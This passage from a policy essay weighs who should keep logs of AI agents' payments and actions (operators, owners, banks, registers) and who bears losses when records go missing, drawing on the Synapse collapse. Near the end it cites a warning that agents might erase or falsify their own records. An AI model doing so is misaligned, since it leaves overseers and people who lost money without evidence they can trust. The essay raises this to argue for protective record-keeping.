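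Setting a higher standard for specialised agents could also backfire. According to Kolt, it could discourage well-resourced companies from building them and leave the work to companies that do it less well. If only "payment agents" had to keep full records, operators would describe their products as general assistants. A better rule would depend on what the agent does, so moving $40,000 would require a full record whether the operator sells the agent for banking or for travel planning.

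### What the owner should keep

The owner sets the task, often for reasons the operator can't know. If a company's agent pays $40,000 to a new supplier after an employee types "clear the outstanding invoices", the operator can prove that the employee typed those words. Only the company can show that the employee had authority to spend $40,000, or that the supplier delivered anything.

A business should therefore record who may instruct its agents and up to what amount. It has other reasons to do so. Gabison and Xian explain that a business can be liable to outsiders for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. Many businesses also answer to a regulator, which will usually have more power over them than over a software company they hired.

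Standing instructions need particular care because an agent may keep carrying them out long after the employee who gave them has changed jobs, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper calls for a named person behind every consequential decision, including an agent's standing instructions, and a record made before anyone acts on the decision. For a weekly payment, that would mean updating the name whenever the named person leaves.

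A human signature is less useful when one person approves too many decisions. ZwillGen imagines an adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts but can't really exercise judgment over any single decision. A brokerage that logs such approvals should also record how long the adviser spent on each one, because 500 approvals in four minutes would be very weak evidence that the adviser reviewed them properly.

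A consumer shouldn't have to keep any records, because she doesn't employ anyone whose authority might be in doubt and the operator already has her instructions. She should bear the consequences of deleting those instructions only if the operator had already warned her that they concern a recent payment.

### Dividing the records

The fairest division is for each party to keep what only it can see. The operator would keep its log, the model developer would record the version in use, the bank or shop would keep the transaction and any permission the agent presented, and a business that owns an agent would keep its internal approvals.

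The obvious danger is that everyone blames someone else. Kolt discusses this as the "many hands" problem, in which so many companies contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. An owner with a missing $40,000 shouldn't have to write to four companies and work out which of them is wrong. One company should therefore have to collect the whole record for her and bear the loss if a required part is missing. It can then claim against whichever supplier failed to keep that part. The arrangements would look like this:

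| Arrangement | Who should keep the action log | Who should answer to the person who lost money |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer uses a hosted agent | The operator | The operator |
| A brokerage uses a hosted agent for its clients | The operator, with a full copy at the brokerage | The brokerage, which can then claim from the operator |
| A firm builds an agent for its clients on rented infrastructure | The firm | The firm |
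| A business runs an agent on its own computers | The business | The business |
| A private person runs an agent on a laptop | Nobody by law, but the software should log by default | Nobody, unless the money belonged to someone else |

The brokerage answers to the client even when the operator lost the log, because only the brokerage could choose the operator and negotiate the contract. The brokerage can protect itself by keeping a copy of the log.

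### Would registering agents help?

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a public register that ties each AI agent to at least one identified person or company. They compare this with the agent identifiers that Kolt discusses, which show that a particular agent took part in a transaction. The register would also identify whoever is legally answerable for it.

Each registered agent would have documents that set out its authority, partly in a form software can check. Before the agent acted, each party's software would check the action against these documents and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. If the owner had set a limit of $5,000 per transfer, the bank's software would have refused the $40,000 transfer or referred it to a person for approval. The parties would also have access to a record of the check, so the operator's storage fault might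 not have destroyed all the evidence.

The register would contain much less. It would hold basic legal details and, to protect privacy, identities in a form that doesn't reveal names. It wouldn't need to show the documents or the agent's transactions. Blycha and colleagues want the register to be independent of every operator and every company that deploys agents, so that governments don't have to rely on a company's word about its own products. A government could run the register or accredit someone else to do it.

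The register could help find the responsible party, but it doesn't by itself determine who must keep the log. When the scheme is linked to national digital identities, the person who holds the identity registers the agent and is listed as its owner. A bank tracing a consumer's agent through the register might therefore find only the woman who denies authorising the payment. The scheme allows more than one responsible party, so the register should also list the operator and specify that the operator keeps the log.

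A registration scheme also needs someone to enforce it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require businesses and platforms to check an agent's registration. It suggests that those that fail to do so could share liability for the harm, and that unregistered agents should be shut out of the legitimate financial system. The check is reasonable for a bank about to send $40,000, but it might cost a small shop more than the shirt it is selling. People who run their own agents could also be unable to pay for anything until they registered.

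Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme protects people only to the extent that agents are registered, and they list testing it in practice as an open question. The EU already requires certain high-risk AI systems to be registered, but Blycha and colleagues think the rule probably doesn't cover most agents. A duty to keep logs could start much sooner, because an operator can comply without waiting for banks, shops or other countries to join.

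### Cost, missing logs and unfair contracts

Text records are cheap to store, even for the small operators who will object to the cost. If each task produced one megabyte of text, the records of a million tasks would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Screenshots take up far more space, which is another reason to delete most of them early. Handling disputes would cost more than storing text, but that cost grows with the number of customers. A law could reduce the burden by requiring full records only when an agent spends money, sends a message or changes an account, and a short entry when it just reads a page.

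Exempting small operators altogether would be a mistake. A young company is more likely to fail or lose data than a large one, and its customers need the records just as much.

A duty to keep records can also encourage companies to create fewer of them. An operator that expects its logs to be used against it may stop recording the agent's intermediate steps, or let the agent approve payments through a channel that leaves no trace. The law should therefore list the minimum contents of the records and treat an item the operator never recorded like one it lost. In the $40,000 dispute, the operator would gain nothing by having no log, because it would still have to prove that the owner gave permission.

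An operator may respond to the presumption against it by refusing large transfers or asking the owner to confirm them through her bank. That would be welcome for a $40,000 transfer, but the same response to a $28 shirt purchase would make the agent much less useful. The presumption could therefore apply only above a modest amount, with a small fixed payment below that amount.

Contracts are the hardest problem. Gabison and Xian cite the Coase theorem, the economic idea that parties can negotiate a sensible division of risk once the law has made their rights clear. That may work between a brokerage and an operator, which both have lawyers, but not for a consumer who can only accept the operator's standard terms.

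A ban on waiving the duty isn't enough, because the operator can get the same result through other terms. It could keep the duty to log but require the owner to reimburse any loss caused by a missing record. It could also require her to report an unauthorised payment within seven days, or limit its liability to one month's subscription, which could leave her with $20 on a $40,000 claim. The law should invalidate all of these terms in consumer contracts. Businesses could still agree on who stores what and who pays whom, as long as their agreement doesn't reduce what the brokerage owes its clients.

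### What happened at Synapse

The collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies shows what can go wrong when several companies each keep part of a record. Synapse, which filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, made software that connected financial apps, such as Yotta, with the banks that held their customers' money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, alleged that Synapse neither kept adequate records of where customers' money was nor made sure its records matched the banks'. According to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, the banks held between $60 million and $90 million less than Synapse's records showed. Fintech Business Weekly reports a similar range from the bankruptcy trustee, $65 million to $95 million.

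Customers couldn't withdraw anything for weeks or months while the banks compared the records. When Evolve Bank & Trust, one of Synapse's main partner banks, finished its own calculation, some customers learned that it would pay them almost nothing. Banking Dive saw screenshots from one who was offered $0.84 on a balance of $10,328 and another who was offered $9.01 on $28,660.

The CFPB sued Synapse in August 2025 and obtained a $1 penalty, which let it compensate customers from a fund of penalties paid by other companies. That November, it set aside $46,248,291 for them, between about half and three-quarters of the shortfall it had estimated, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* cautions that this may not repay everyone in full. Six months later, the CFPB still hadn't begun to take claims, according to the *Notice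 to California Yotta Technologies Inc. Customers* (2026) from California's financial regulator, the DFPI. The DFPI also fined Yotta $1 million and ordered it to tell its Californian customers about the fund, Banking Dive reports.

An owner who wins $40,000 from an AI operator may collect little of it if the operator is bankrupt. Blycha and colleagues describe a registration scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that includes a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available to meet claims. A bond or insurance would make sense for operators whose agents can make large payments, but would be excessive for one whose agent only books restaurants.

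In September 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, responded to the collapse with a proposed rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024). It covered bank accounts that a company holds for other people and that those people can use for payments. The FDIC wanted to work out quickly who owned the money if the bank failed. Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts* explains that a bank could still have let another company keep the records, but only with continuous access to them, a daily reconciliation and a yearly independent check.

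The FDIC withdrew several other proposals in early 2025 but didn't say what it would do with this one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). It doesn't seem to have adopted the rule since. Its November 2026 proposal on similar accounts instead covers how banks can pay the financial technology companies that run deposit programmes, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026).

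Dividing the record-keeping between Synapse and its banks wasn't enough, because someone also had to compare their records while the differences were still small. If two sets of books agree on Monday and differ by $5,000 on Tuesday, staff need to check only one day's transfers, but after two years of unexplained differences they may have to check millions of transfers.

An AI operator should compare its log every day with the payments that banks and shops attribute to its agents. This is straightforward when an agent has its own credentials. If the agent uses the owner's login, the operator would have to ask the owner about any payment missing from the log. The operator could also compare the number of messages in its log with the number that the e-mail service sent for the agent.

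The operator should also send a copy of the log to someone else as the agent works. A brokerage can keep the copy in its own archive. For consumers, the operator could pay an independent company to store an encrypted copy that the company couldn't read and would release only to the owner or under a court order. The copy would survive if the operator went bankrupt or its storage failed. It would also be out of the agent's reach. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents might erase or falsify their own records if nobody builds a robust system for keeping them.

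A copy repeats any mistake in the original, so it doesn't replace the daily comparison. In the $40,000 dispute, the comparison would have shown on Wednesday morning that the bank had made a transfer the operator had no record of. The operator could then have retrieved that hour's records from the outside copy. Without an outside copy, it could still have asked the model developer for the text that passed through the model, including the owner's instruction. Some developers keep that text for up to 30 days. If nobody checks until the owner complains six weeks later, it will probably be gone too.
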